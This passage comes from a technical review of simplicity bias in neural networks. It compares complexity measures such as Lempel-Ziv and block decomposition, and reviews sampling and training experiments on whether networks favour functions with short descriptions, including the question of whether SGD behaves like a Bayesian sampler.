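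- Generalisation complexity adds the chance that the output changes when one input is flipped to the chance that it changes when two are flipped.
- The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which flipping some single digit changes the output.

All four correlated with Lempel-Ziv complexity across functions sampled from random networks. For two particular cues, they can give quite different answers. The definitions imply these values for seven inputs:

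| Measure | Copy one input | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 (maximum) | 1 (maximum) |
| Smallest "or of ands" expression | A single variable | 64 terms of seven variables each |
| Generalisation complexity | 0.43 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio | 1 (maximum) | 1 (maximum) |

The two functions have the same entropy and the same critical sample ratio. Parity has the same generalisation complexity as an average random function, even though a very short program can compute it. Its Boolean complexity is very high, but only because of the permitted operations. If expressions could also use "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, parity would need only six operations. These measures avoid the problem of input order, but each defines simplicity differently.

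### Why compressors seem to agree

Researchers often defend a complexity measure by showing that it correlates with others, but the strength of this evidence depends on which strings they compare. Fewer than one string in a billion can be compressed by 30 bits or more, so a random sample consists almost entirely of strings that are complex by every measure. Researchers using such a sample could miss even complete disagreement between two measures about simple strings.

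Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Typical Strings*, found a way to sample the simple strings as well. Their method sets a series of ceilings on complexity, from the maximum down to the minimum, and keeps one string under each. At every step, it flips one random digit in each string and accepts the change only if the string stays under its ceiling. It also records how often each string is also under the next ceiling down.

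These frequencies give the size of each set of strings relative to the one above it. Suppose one in eight strings under each ceiling also falls under the next. After ten ceilings, about one in a billion of all strings remain, but no step depends on an event rarer than one in eight. When a string falls under the next ceiling, the method also swaps it with the current string at that ceiling. The swaps matter because strings of similar complexity can be very different. The two simplest strings, all zeros and all ones, differ in every digit, and a walk that flipped single digits under a low ceiling could not get from one to the other.

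The method matched the exact results for all 2^30 strings of 30 digits on the three measures for which Erturk and colleagues made this check. For longer strings, they gave each level of complexity equal weight in the sample, however few strings it contained, and used this to compare five measures on strings of 200 digits:

- LZ76 is the measure described above, though they use the forward parse for their main results.
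- LZ78 is a later Lempel-Ziv algorithm, in which each new word must extend an earlier word by one digit. It cannot copy an arbitrary earlier passage.
- Context tree weighting predicts each digit from the preceding ones by averaging many simple statistical models, and adds up the cost of its errors. Prequential code length works on a similar principle, with a trained network making the predictions.
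- Block entropy measures how evenly the string's short substrings are distributed, so it is low when a few of them dominate. The main comparison uses substrings of 10 digits.
- The block decomposition method adds up precomputed complexities of short pieces of the string.

Context tree weighting and LZ76 agreed closely, except among the most complex strings. This is a little surprising, because LZ76 agreed less well with LZ78, which is more closely related to it. Strings that were simple under the block decomposition method were generally simple under LZ76, but many strings that were simple under LZ76 were complex under block decomposition. LZ78 and block decomposition each rated some strings as simple that the other rated as complex, which suggests that they detect different kinds of pattern.

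The other four measures all correlated well with block entropy computed over 10-digit substrings. With single digits, block entropy is the ordinary entropy of the string, which is high for many simple strings, such as 0101…01, where half the digits are ones.

Erturk and colleagues also measured how much the complexity changes, on average, when one digit of a string flips.

| Measure | Random strings | Equal weight for each complexity level |
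|---|---|---|
| LZ78 | 3.0 | 36 |
| LZ76 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Context tree weighting | 0.18 | 4.1 |
| Block entropy | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Block decomposition | 1.5 | 19 |

On random strings, the two Lempel-Ziv measures look equally stable. When simple strings count for more, LZ78 is nearly five times as sensitive as LZ76. (Block decomposition has a wider range of values than the others. On a common scale from 0 to 200, its sensitivity falls from 19 to 7.2, close to the 6.6 for LZ76.)

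Flipping a digit in a truth table is the same as adding an exception to a cue. Naming the exception's position takes log2(200), or about 7.6 bits, plus a little overhead, so Kolmogorov complexity cannot rise by much more than that. LZ78's estimate changes by 36 bits on average, which greatly overstates the complexity a single exception adds. LZ78 would therefore be a poor choice for comparing a simple rule with a rule that has a few exceptions. LZ76 and context tree weighting look safer.

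However, the agreement between the two measures does not validate the choice of input order. Both depend on repetition in the same string, so an ordering that scatters a function's regularities can make both overestimate its complexity. The sample was also drawn evenly across complexity levels, while a network may produce a different mix.

### Estimates from small computers

The block decomposition method is the most direct attempt to estimate Kolmogorov complexity. It relies on the coding theorem, according to which random programs print simple strings most often. Researchers ran many very small Turing machines (simple abstract computers), counted how often they printed each short string, and took −log2 of each frequency to estimate the string's complexity. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues,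 2026) reports that the most extensive table of these estimates covers more than 26 trillion machines and took 450 days of processor time.

The table goes up to strings of only 12 digits, so the method cuts longer strings into blocks. It adds the tabulated complexity of each different block and, for a block that occurs m times, another log2(m) bits:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(y) + log2(m)]

The sum runs over the different blocks y, and CTM(y) is the value in the table.

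Erturk and colleagues found that this formula behaves much like a count of different blocks. Tabulated values for 12-digit blocks range from about 25.6 to 37.5 bits, while repeating a block up to 16 times adds at most 4 bits. In a sample of 10,000 strings of 200 digits, the number of different blocks accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the total. The estimates also form clusters, roughly one for each possible number of different blocks.

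The estimate for a truth table can depend heavily on where the table is cut into blocks. A table of 128 digits contains ten complete blocks of 12. For "copy the last input", the table is 0101…, so all ten blocks are identical and the estimate is at most about 41 bits. For "copy the first input", five blocks are all zeros, four are all ones and one contains both, so the estimate is at least 81 bits. Renaming the inputs therefore changes the estimate by at least 40 bits, although LZ76 gives the two functions the same complexity.

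Erturk and colleagues also tried overlapping blocks, with a new block starting at every digit. This removed the clusters, but the number of strings dropped abruptly by about four orders of magnitude at one level of complexity, which they could not explain.

### Measuring the weights of trained networks

Some researchers have applied these estimates to the weights of trained networks, measuring a grid of numbers instead of a truth table. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, studied networks whose weights can take only two values. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that the block decomposition estimate in that study tracked training more closely than entropy did.

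To cover ordinary networks, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues round each weight to one of 256 levels, which they write as an eight-digit binary number. They collect the leading digits of all the weights in a layer into one grid, the next digits into another, and so on. They then cut each grid into four-by-four blocks, apply the block decomposition formula, and compare the total with the total for random weights.

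In networks trained to recognise images of clothing, the complexity of the weights fell as more training data improved accuracy. It rose again when a network began to overfit, fitting its training data at the expense of new examples. Across 100 pretrained image models, the reduction in complexity was concentrated in the leading digits of the weights, while the last digits remained close to random.

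These results concern how compressible the weights are, which is different from the description length of the function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged but reorders rows and columns of the weight matrices. This changes the blocks in those matrices, which can change the compressibility estimate.

The layout of the grid raises the same problem as the order of a truth table. Convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, store their weights in four dimensions, which the researchers must flatten into two. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues tried four alternative layouts on five models. Three layouts kept the weights of each filter patch together and changed the ratio to random weights by at most 1.6 percentage points. The fourth separated those weights and changed the ratio by up to 12.5 points in one model and 6.7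 in another. These larger changes suggest that the measure detects structure in these layers mainly when the layout puts related weights next to each other, although the main text describes the effect of reshaping as negligible.

The measure also grows more slowly as weights are added. A four-by-four block of binary digits has 65,536 possible patterns, and a random grid of about 2.4 million weights already contains roughly 90 per cent of them. Adding more weights therefore mostly increases the counts of patterns already present, and the formula uses only the logarithm of each count. Splitting the weights into eight grids delays this slowdown compared with putting all the digits in one long string, but the method then treats the grids as independent. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the complexity if the grids share information.

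Measuring a network's weights also cannot predict which of two cues that network will learn to use, because the weights exist only after training. Training a separate network on each cue would avoid this problem, but the ranking of the cues would still depend on how training happened to arrange the weights in those networks.

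## Experiments that sample untrained networks

The most cited evidence for a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity comes from untrained networks. Experimenters draw the weights at random many times to estimate the prior over functions. They have found a strong preference for functions that are simple by several measures. However, much of this preference may be for functions that give nearly every input the same output, and its strength depends on how the network is built.

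### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified linear units (ReLUs) each, and one binary output. A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They sampled up to 10^10 settings of the weights and counted how often each truth table appeared. They also checked that the network could produce almost all of the 2^128 possible truth tables, so limits on what it could compute could not explain why some appeared more often than others.

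Some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the curve closely followed Zipf's law, under which the probability of an item is inversely proportional to its rank:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

Here r is the function's rank and N is the number of possible functions, 2^128. N fixes ln N at about 89, so the formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and the hundredth most common about 1 in 8,900. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

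The sample covers only the top of this ranking. A function with a probability far below 10^-10 will probably never appear in 10^10 draws, and by the formula, only about 110 million of the 3 × 10^38 functions have probabilities above 10^-10. The draws therefore cover at most ten of the estimated 39 orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolated.

Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted how often each function appeared in 10^8 draws against its Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity. All the frequent functions had low complexity, and the highest frequency at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, in line with the simplicity-bias bound. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once. Such a function gets an estimated probability of 10^-8, the smallest nonzero estimate possible with this sample, even if its true probability is 10^-30.

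Leaving functions that appeared only once off the plot is reasonable, but it removes most of the random networks. If Zipf's law holds all the way down the ranking, about five in six of the 10^8 draws produced such a function.

The researchers also varied the number of layers. Complex functions became more common as the network grew from a perceptron, which has no hidden layer, to two hidden layers, probably because the larger network can compute many more functions. Adding more hidden layers shifted the distribution towards simpler functions.

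### Other measures and a larger network

Frequency also fell as entropy, Boolean complexity, generalisation complexity or the critical sample ratio rose. Valle Pérez and colleagues take this agreement between measures as a sign that the result is robust.

The agreement is weaker evidence because random networks often produce truth tables with very few ones or very few zeros, which are simple by every measure. For example, the function that outputs 1 only when all seven inputs are 1 has an entropy of 0.07 out of a maximum of 1, a critical sample ratio of 0.06, a generalisation complexity of 0.03 and a low LZ complexity of 17.5 bits, and a single "and" term expresses it. If most of the frequent functions are like this, frequency will fall as complexity rises whichever measure is used. To tell the measures apart, we need functions like 0101…, which has maximum entropy but low LZ complexity.

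Valle Pérez and colleagues then looked for the same bias in a convolutional network with four layers. They took 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and recorded which images a random network labelled 0 and which it labelled 1. There are 2^1000 ways to label the images, so counting repeats was hopeless. The researchers instead calculated the probability of each labelling from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks. (They had tested this approach by counting how random networks labelled sets of ten handwritten digits, and the two methods agreed closely.)

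They also replaced LZ complexity with the critical sample ratio. For images, this is the share of the sample for which some other input within a fixed distance gets a different label. Across 250 random networks, labellings with a lower ratio were more probable.

This replacement changes what the experiment measures. The critical sample ratio depends on how many images lie close to a boundary between the two labels, not on how many bits it takes to describe the labels. It also depends on more than the labels themselves, since two networks can label all 1,000 images identically and still differ on the inputs nearby. LZ complexity would hardly have worked better, because photographs have no natural order and a compressor can exploit little in a randomly ordered list of labels except an excess of zeros or ones. The result is evidence that random convolutional networks tend to give similar images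 the same label. Such functions may also tend to have short descriptions, but the experiment did not test that.

### Counting the ones

A theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* shows how a preference for lopsided truth tables can arise. It concerns a perceptron whose weighted sum has no added constant. Let T be the number of ones in its truth table. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric, so that every combination of signs is equally likely, then for n inputs

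P(T = t) = 2^-n for t = 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1

In other words, every possible number of ones is equally likely. The proof chooses the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose there are two inputs, with weights of sizes 1 and 2. The four combinations of signs give these truth tables:

| Weights | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
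| +1, −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, +2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each number of ones appears exactly once. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of inputs and almost any weight sizes.

A random truth table with seven inputs usually has close to 64 ones and has none with probability 2^-128, whereas a random perceptron computes the all-zeros function with probability 1 in 128. Few functions have very few ones, so each of them gets a large share of the perceptron's probability. For example, a perceptron can compute only seven functions with exactly one 1, and their average probability is 1 in 896.

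Functions with few ones also have short descriptions, because we can list the positions of the ones, however irregular they are. There are about 10.7 million ways to place four ones among 128 digits, so the list takes about 23 bits, plus about 7 bits for the number of ones. A network biased only towards an uneven balance of zeros and ones would therefore also produce compressible functions more often, and its plot of frequency against LZ complexity would slope downwards.

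This problem is worse in deeper networks. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that adding a layer to an infinitely wide ReLU network without bias terms never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. As the number of layers grows, nearly all the probability falls on the two constant functions. They also found that random convolutional networks tend to produce lopsided labels for photographs and handwritten digits. The trend that Valle Pérez and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 could have the same cause, since a network that gives almost all images the same label probably has few images near a boundary.

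Pointing (2024), in *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, showed that a preference for low entropy can by itself produce a trend towards low LZ complexity. She sampled quantum neural networks, quantum circuits with adjustable parameters, and compared several ways of encoding the inputs. With three of the encodings, functions with lower LZ complexity appeared more often. Further tests showed that two of these three merely favoured low entropy, since networks using them generalised poorly on simple but evenly balanced functions such as 0101…. One of these two also strongly favoured parity, which has high entropy and high LZ complexity. A general trend towards low LZ complexity can therefore coexist with a strong preference for one function whose LZ complexity is high.

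### Functions with equal entropy

Comparing only functions with the same number of ones in their truth tables removes the effect of entropy. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues did this with 10^8 random perceptrons and found that simpler functions still tended to be more frequent within these groups. The tendency was clearest for numbers such as 16 and 64, which allow very regular truth tables. For example, the most frequent functions with 64 ones were the seven that copy a single input.

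Entropy is also fixed for a perceptron without an added constant if its inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Flipping the sign of every input then flips the sign of the weighted sum, so the perceptron outputs 1 for exactly half of its inputs. All the functions it can compute therefore have maximum entropy, but some were still much more frequent than others, and frequency again fell as LZ complexity rose. Low entropy therefore doesn't fully explain why some functions are more frequent, at least for perceptrons.

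These experiments come close to comparing named functions, because "copy the last input" is a rule an experimenter might well use as a cue. Its probability can be calculated. With inputs of 0 and 1, a perceptron copies the last input when the last weight is positive, all the other weights are negative, and the last weight is larger in magnitude than the others combined. If each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the probability is 1/(2^n n!). For five inputs, this is 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for functions with the same number of ones. With Gaussian weights, which follow a bell curve, the researchers estimated that the function is about ten times as likely as the average.

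With three inputs, we can compare "copy the third input" directly with another function of equal entropy, which outputs 1 when the first two inputs contain more ones than the third. The geometry of the weights gives these probabilities:

| Function | Truth table | Weights spread evenly from −1 to 1 | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the third input | 01010101 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 37 |
| More ones in the first two inputs than in the third | 00101011 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 68 |

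The two functions are equally likely when the weights are drawn from a uniform distribution, but copying is nearly twice as likely as the other function when the weights are Gaussian. Both functions have an LZ complexity of 9 bits, so changing the weight distribution changes their relative probability without changing their description lengths. The theorem on the number of ones holds for both distributions, but it doesn't determine which functions with the same number of ones are more likely.

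### Changing the activation function

An activation function, such as the familiar ReLU, is the rule a unit uses to turn its total input into an output. *Neural Redshift* reports sampling experiments with activation functions other than ReLU. The researchers gave random networks two continuous inputs and recorded the output at each point of a 64-by-64 grid, so each function became a greyscale picture.

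They measured the complexity of these pictures in three ways: the average frequency of the waves that add up to the picture, a similar average for polynomials, and an LZ compressor applied to the outputs after rounding them to ten levels. The three measures correlated closely. Scanning the grid in a different order barely changed the LZ measure, unlike reordering the truth table of a single Boolean function. This may be because the scanning patterns they tried, such as spirals and zigzags, mostly keep neighbouring points together.

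Nearly all the random ReLU networks produced simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh (an S-shaped curve), Gaussian or sine activations produced much more complex pictures when they had large weights or many layers. This is because doubling the input to a ReLU only doubles its output, while a sine unit with larger weights goes through more cycles over the same range of inputs.

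Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the pictures simpler, while multiplying internal signals together made them more complex. Adding units to each layer had no effect. The same pattern appeared in untrained versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 generated fairly repetitive sequences with its standard activation function and more complex ones with tanh or sine.

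As a counterexample, the researchers built a network whose adjustable weights set the strengths and positions of a fixed set of sine waves, with no preference for low frequencies. Its random functions looked like noise. Trained on part of an image, it reproduced those pixels perfectly but gave essentially random values for the rest. A system can therefore have adjustable weights and learn by gradient descent without a useful preference for simple functions.

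Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that the bias can also disappear in tanh networks with large weights. In this regime, which they call chaotic, each layer makes the signals from different inputs less alike. After enough layers, the signals from two inputs are unrelated unless the inputs are exact opposites. All the functions the network can still compute then become equally likely, which the simplicity-bias bound permits.

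### From untrained networks to cues

*Neural Redshift* also tested whether the complexity of untrained networks is related to the cues that trained ones use. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of uniform grey, which the paper calls the colour. Both the digit and the colour indicated the correct label, a number between 0 and 1, during training, but only one of them did during testing.

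The experiments varied the bias by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With small constants, untrained tanh, Gaussian and sine networks computed simple functions, and after training they relied on the colour. With larger constants, the untrained networks computed more complex functions, and the trained ones became better at using the digit. Performance on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant.

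The cue that networks learned more easily changed even though the training task, and so the description length of each cue, stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that description length alone determines which cue is easier to learn. But it is not a clean test, because the researchers replaced the colour with a random one in 3 per cent of the training images, which made it slightly less predictive than the digit. They also assumed that the colour was the simpler cue, and applied their complexity measure to the untrained networks instead of the cues.

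Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to design the activation function. Their training images each combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which could predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was about 10 per cent, no better than chance.

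The algorithm then adjusted the shape of the activation function, repeatedly training new networks and keeping changes that helped them classify images by the photograph. Networks trained from scratch with the resulting function made more use of the photograph, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. The experiment shows that the choice of activation function can change which cue a network relies on. It does not show that complexity is the reason, because the algorithm directly rewarded use of the photograph. In a separate task with photographs of house numbers, Teney and colleagues also found that networks with the same measured complexity could differ in accuracy. They conclude that complexity is only one aspect of a network's preferences.

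Sampling could compare two cues without any complexity measure. An experimenter would write down each cue's truth table and count how often it appears among the sampled networks. If one appeared 4,000 times and the other 500 times, the estimated prior odds would be 8 to 1. The experimenter could then check whether the more frequent cue was the one with the shorter description. This method would work only for fairly common functions. If neither cue appeared in 10^10 draws, each one's probability would probably be below 3 × 10^-10, but we couldn't tell which was more likely.

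Even so, the result would apply only to untrained networks. *Neural Redshift* hypothesizes that architectures that produce more complex functions before training also learn more complex functions, but the exact relationship is unknown. Finding out whether networks adopt the more frequent cue would still require training them on data that both cues fit.

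## Experiments that train networks on one target function

Sampling shows which functions a network tends to compute before training. To study training, researchers have mostly worked with one target function at a time. They train the network on the target's outputs for some of the possible inputs until it gets all of these right, then test it on the remaining inputs. They repeat this with targets of different complexity.

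A learner with no bias among the functions that fit the training data would get half of the test inputs wrong on average, whatever the target. If a network does much better than this on simple targets, it must have a bias that helps on those targets.

### Error and the complexity of the target

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this experiment on the seven-input network they had sampled, averaging over 500 random starting points and training sets. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often failed to fit all the training labels, so they used a variant called advSGD, which tracks the network's recent errors on each example and trains more often on the examples with the largest errors. Error on the unseen inputs rose with the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity of the target.

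The choice of target functions limits what this result shows. Valle Pérez and colleagues generated the targets by setting the network's own weights at random, so the targets were functions that this network readily produces. Such a sample would rarely include simple functions that the network seldom produces, although these are the most likely exceptions to the link between complexity and error.

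Low entropy could also produce the trend. A target that outputs 1 for only three of the 128 inputs usually has low LZ complexity, and a network that always outputs 0 is right about 98 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore ran a version using only targets with an entropy of 1.0, which have 64 zeros and 64 ones. They used a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, and drew 64 training examples with replacement, which cover about 50 different inputs on average. Error still varied considerably between targets and tended to rise with LZ complexity.

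Entropy does not explain the whole trend. But error also rose with generalisation complexity, which measures how often the output changes when one or two inputs flip. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether the network is biased towards functions with short descriptions or functions whose output is stable under small changes to the input.

LZ complexity also did not distinguish some targets on which the network performed very differently. The network generalised on some non-random functions with maximal LZ scores, but did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, on truly random functions.

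Valle Pérez and colleagues attribute this to LZ being a weak measure, but the network had also generated these targets from random weights, which made them easier for it to find again. The targets do have fairly short descriptions if we use the network as the code, but a prediction based on that code would be circular. Under either explanation, two cues could share the maximal LZ score and still differ greatly in how easily a network learns them.

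### Weakening the bias

A correlation between complexity and error does not show whether the bias towards simple functions causes the good performance or merely accompanies it. To address this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their 2023 paper. They used a network with ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units and drew its starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of the weights.

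With σ = 1, the prior over functions is close to that of a ReLU network. With σ = 8, the network is well into the chaotic regime, where the preference for simple functions weakens, though the researchers estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

For each target, they trained the network from 1,000 random starting points. They stopped each run as soon as the network fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested it on the other 64. Each run used a new random training set, but a check with one fixed training set gave similar results. On simple targets, the σ = 8 network made far more errors than the σ = 1 network, but both did badly on very complex targets.

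The number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so even a factor of 10^25 may not keep a network simple. With σ = 1, each function's probability falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With σ = 8, the number of functions grows faster than their probability falls, so most random networks compute complex functions, and training does not correct this.

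In a further experiment, the researchers trained both networks on 100 inputs, which left 28 outputs free and about 268 million functions that fit, and collected 10,000 samples. The σ = 1 network learned only functions with an LZ complexity of about 70 bits or less, while the σ = 8 network learned only functions of about 70 bits or more. The target was the same for both networks, and each function that fit had the same description length for both. The size of the starting weights determined whether the network learned a simple function or a complex one.

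This is good evidence that changing the prior changes what a network learns, so any prediction about two cues has to specify the initialisation as well as their description lengths. Mingard and colleagues call the σ = 8 network "artefactual" because practitioners rarely use such settings, so the prediction might still hold for ordinary networks.

A similar pattern appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where larger starting weights and more layers led to more errors. These experiments measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, so they provide little evidence about description length.

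### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues then tried to predict how complex the learned functions would be, using Bayes' rule. Let ε(f) be the fraction of all 128 inputs on which a function f disagrees with the target. If we pick m training inputs at random, the chance that f gets all of them right is about (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaging over training sets gives

P(f|S) ≈ P(f) (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

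where P(S) is also an average. A function that differs from the target on two inputs fits a training set of 64 with a probability of about 0.37 by this formula. (The exact figure is 0.25, because the training inputs do not repeat.) A function that differs on 20 inputs fits about once in 50,000 training sets.

There are far too many functions to do this one at a time, so the researchers grouped them by LZ complexity:

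P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

They estimated P(K), the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K, by sampling 10^8 untrained networks. They took the average over only the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors, since these are by far the most likely to fit. To find these functions, they went through every function that differs from the target on up to five inputs, about 276 million in all, and sampled functions that differ on more.

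The second factor depends only on the target and the size of the training set. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak gets sharper as the training set grows. Multiplying it by the nearly flat P(K) of the σ = 1 network leaves the peak roughly where it was, while the steep P(K) of the σ = 8 network moves the result towards complex functions.

The predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that both networks learned, across targets and training-set sizes. Averaging over one or 50 functions instead of five made little difference. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude, and they have no independent argument for why it should work.

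The calculation takes the prior from sampling and never uses the simplicity-bias bound, so the method's success supports only the claim that training follows the prior. The claim that the prior follows description length needs separate evidence. The method also predicts only the total probability for each level of complexity, so its prediction for an LZ complexity of 35 bits could be correct even if one function at that level were a thousand times as probable as another.

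### The contest inside each run

Although these experiments have only one target, every run tests which function the network learns out of the 2^64 that fit the 64 training inputs, including the target. In the σ = 1 network, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network typically learned functions more complex than the target.

A network can learn a simpler function than its target if both fit the training data. For example, suppose the target is a simple rule with two exceptions. Listing the exceptions takes about 13 bits, because there are 8,128 possible pairs of inputs. About a quarter of training sets contain neither exception, so the rule fits them as well as the target does. If the prior halves with each extra bit, the rule is about 8,000 times as probable as the target for these training sets, and the network should almost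 always learn the rule.

These results agree with the informal prediction about cues, but they don't test it, because the researchers didn't choose the competing functions. They recorded the LZ complexity and error of each learned function. From these measurements we can tell that the network learned something simpler than the target, but not what rule the learned function followed, if any, or which other simple functions it was favored over.

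Random training sets also make it very unlikely that a cue chosen in advance will fit the training data as well as the target does. For example, if the target is "copy the first input" and the rival is parity, the two agree on 64 of the 128 inputs. There are roughly 2.4 × 10^37 ways to choose 64 training inputs, and only one gives a set that both functions fit. Even a rival that disagrees with the target on only ten inputs fits about one training set in 1,500. A competing-cue design avoids this by selecting training inputs on which the cues agree.

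An appendix to the 2023 paper comes closest to comparing named rules. Mingard and colleagues trained five-input networks on half of the truth table for several hand-picked targets, including 0011 and 1001, each repeated eight times. The first copies the fourth input, and the second outputs 1 when the fourth and fifth inputs are equal. Both have an LZ complexity of 20 bits and maximum entropy.

The network could learn the first function but generalised less well on the second, which the researchers describe as simple but with a low prior probability. None of 10^8 random networks had produced this second function. The network did worse than random guessing on parity. With seven inputs and 100 training points, it generalised well on both parity and the longer version of 1001…, perhaps because the training set was so large.

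Comparing the two 20-bit functions is informative because LZ complexity predicts no difference between them, but the network learned each one separately. The functions give the same label whenever the fifth bit of the input is 1 and opposite labels whenever it is 0, so training on the 16 inputs that end in 1 would have set them against each other. The researchers instead drew 16 training inputs at random.

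### Does training follow the prior?

The odds formula assumes that training finds the fitting functions in proportion to their prior probabilities. In an early test of this, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a target with an LZ complexity of 84 bits and training sets of 118 inputs. That left ten outputs free, so 1,024 functions fitted each training set. They counted how often training found each function and compared this with its probability under a Gaussian process, which stands in for random sampling. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, when the Gaussian process had large weights (σ = 10), but the correlation was significantly worse with σ = 1.

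Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to realistic data, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which process sequences such as text. For each combination of network type and dataset, they trained many networks to zero error and recorded how often each function appeared, identifying a function by its labels on the test examples. They then estimated the probability that a randomly drawn network that fitted the training data would compute the same function.

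The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly. A tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the probability under random sampling, and training mostly found functions in that fraction. The paper concludes that stochastic gradient descent behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", and so is not the main source of the network's bias towards certain functions. It also describes second-order differences in the probabilities between training methods.

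Other researchers have sampled finite networks directly. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that fit every training example. These networks generalised worse than trained ones. The method is limited to very small training sets, at most 32 examples in their experiments, because a random function matches 32 binary labels only once in about four billion attempts. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from molecular simulation on larger datasets and reached the opposite conclusion. In many of their models, the typical network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as a carefully trained one.

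Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. If so, training would find good solutions because they are common.

To test this, they used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, far too many for guessing to work. They instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and it corrects for combinations that have come up often by accepting fewer moves to them. Once it visits all combinations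 about equally often, the size of each one's correction shows how common that combination is. The longest run took 645 hours.

The table gives results for the smallest network. The column for random sampling shows the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training images perfectly. Plain gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, while the stochastic version uses a few at a time.

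| Images | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

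On digits, gradient descent was about 30 percentage points more accurate than random sampling with 30 training images, and about 13 points more accurate with 600. Across the three networks tested, this advantage usually shrank as the training data grew, but it never disappeared, and with 600 images it ranged from 5 to 14 points.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This fits the earlier findings, but their networks are unusual, and 600 images is still a small dataset. The comparison also covers only accuracy. Two learners can be equally accurate but tend to learn different functions, so the gaps in the table do not show whether gradient descent tends to find simpler functions than random sampling does.

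Theory does not settle the matter either. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling exactly in proportion to the prior. They note that a noisy version of gradient descent would in principle sample this way, but only after an unrealistically long time. Some proofs show that random networks generalise if they fit their training data, but according to *Deep lifts* (2026), earlier proofs did not cover deep networks with continuous weights. All such proofs apply to gradient descent only to the extent that it behaves like random sampling.

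### When the match is only approximate

Suppose training finds the function for cue 1 t1 times as often as sampling from the prior would, and the function for cue 2 t2 times as often. The odds then become

P(f1)/P(f2) × t1/t2

If training followed the prior exactly, t1 and t2 would both be 1. But the prior might favour cue 1 by 20 to 1, while training finds cue 1 a fifth as often as the prior implies and cue 2 five times as often. The odds for cue 1 would then fall by a factor of 25, and training would favour cue 2 by 5 to 4. On a graph that covers many orders of magnitude, errors of this size would look like minor scatter around a strong correlation.

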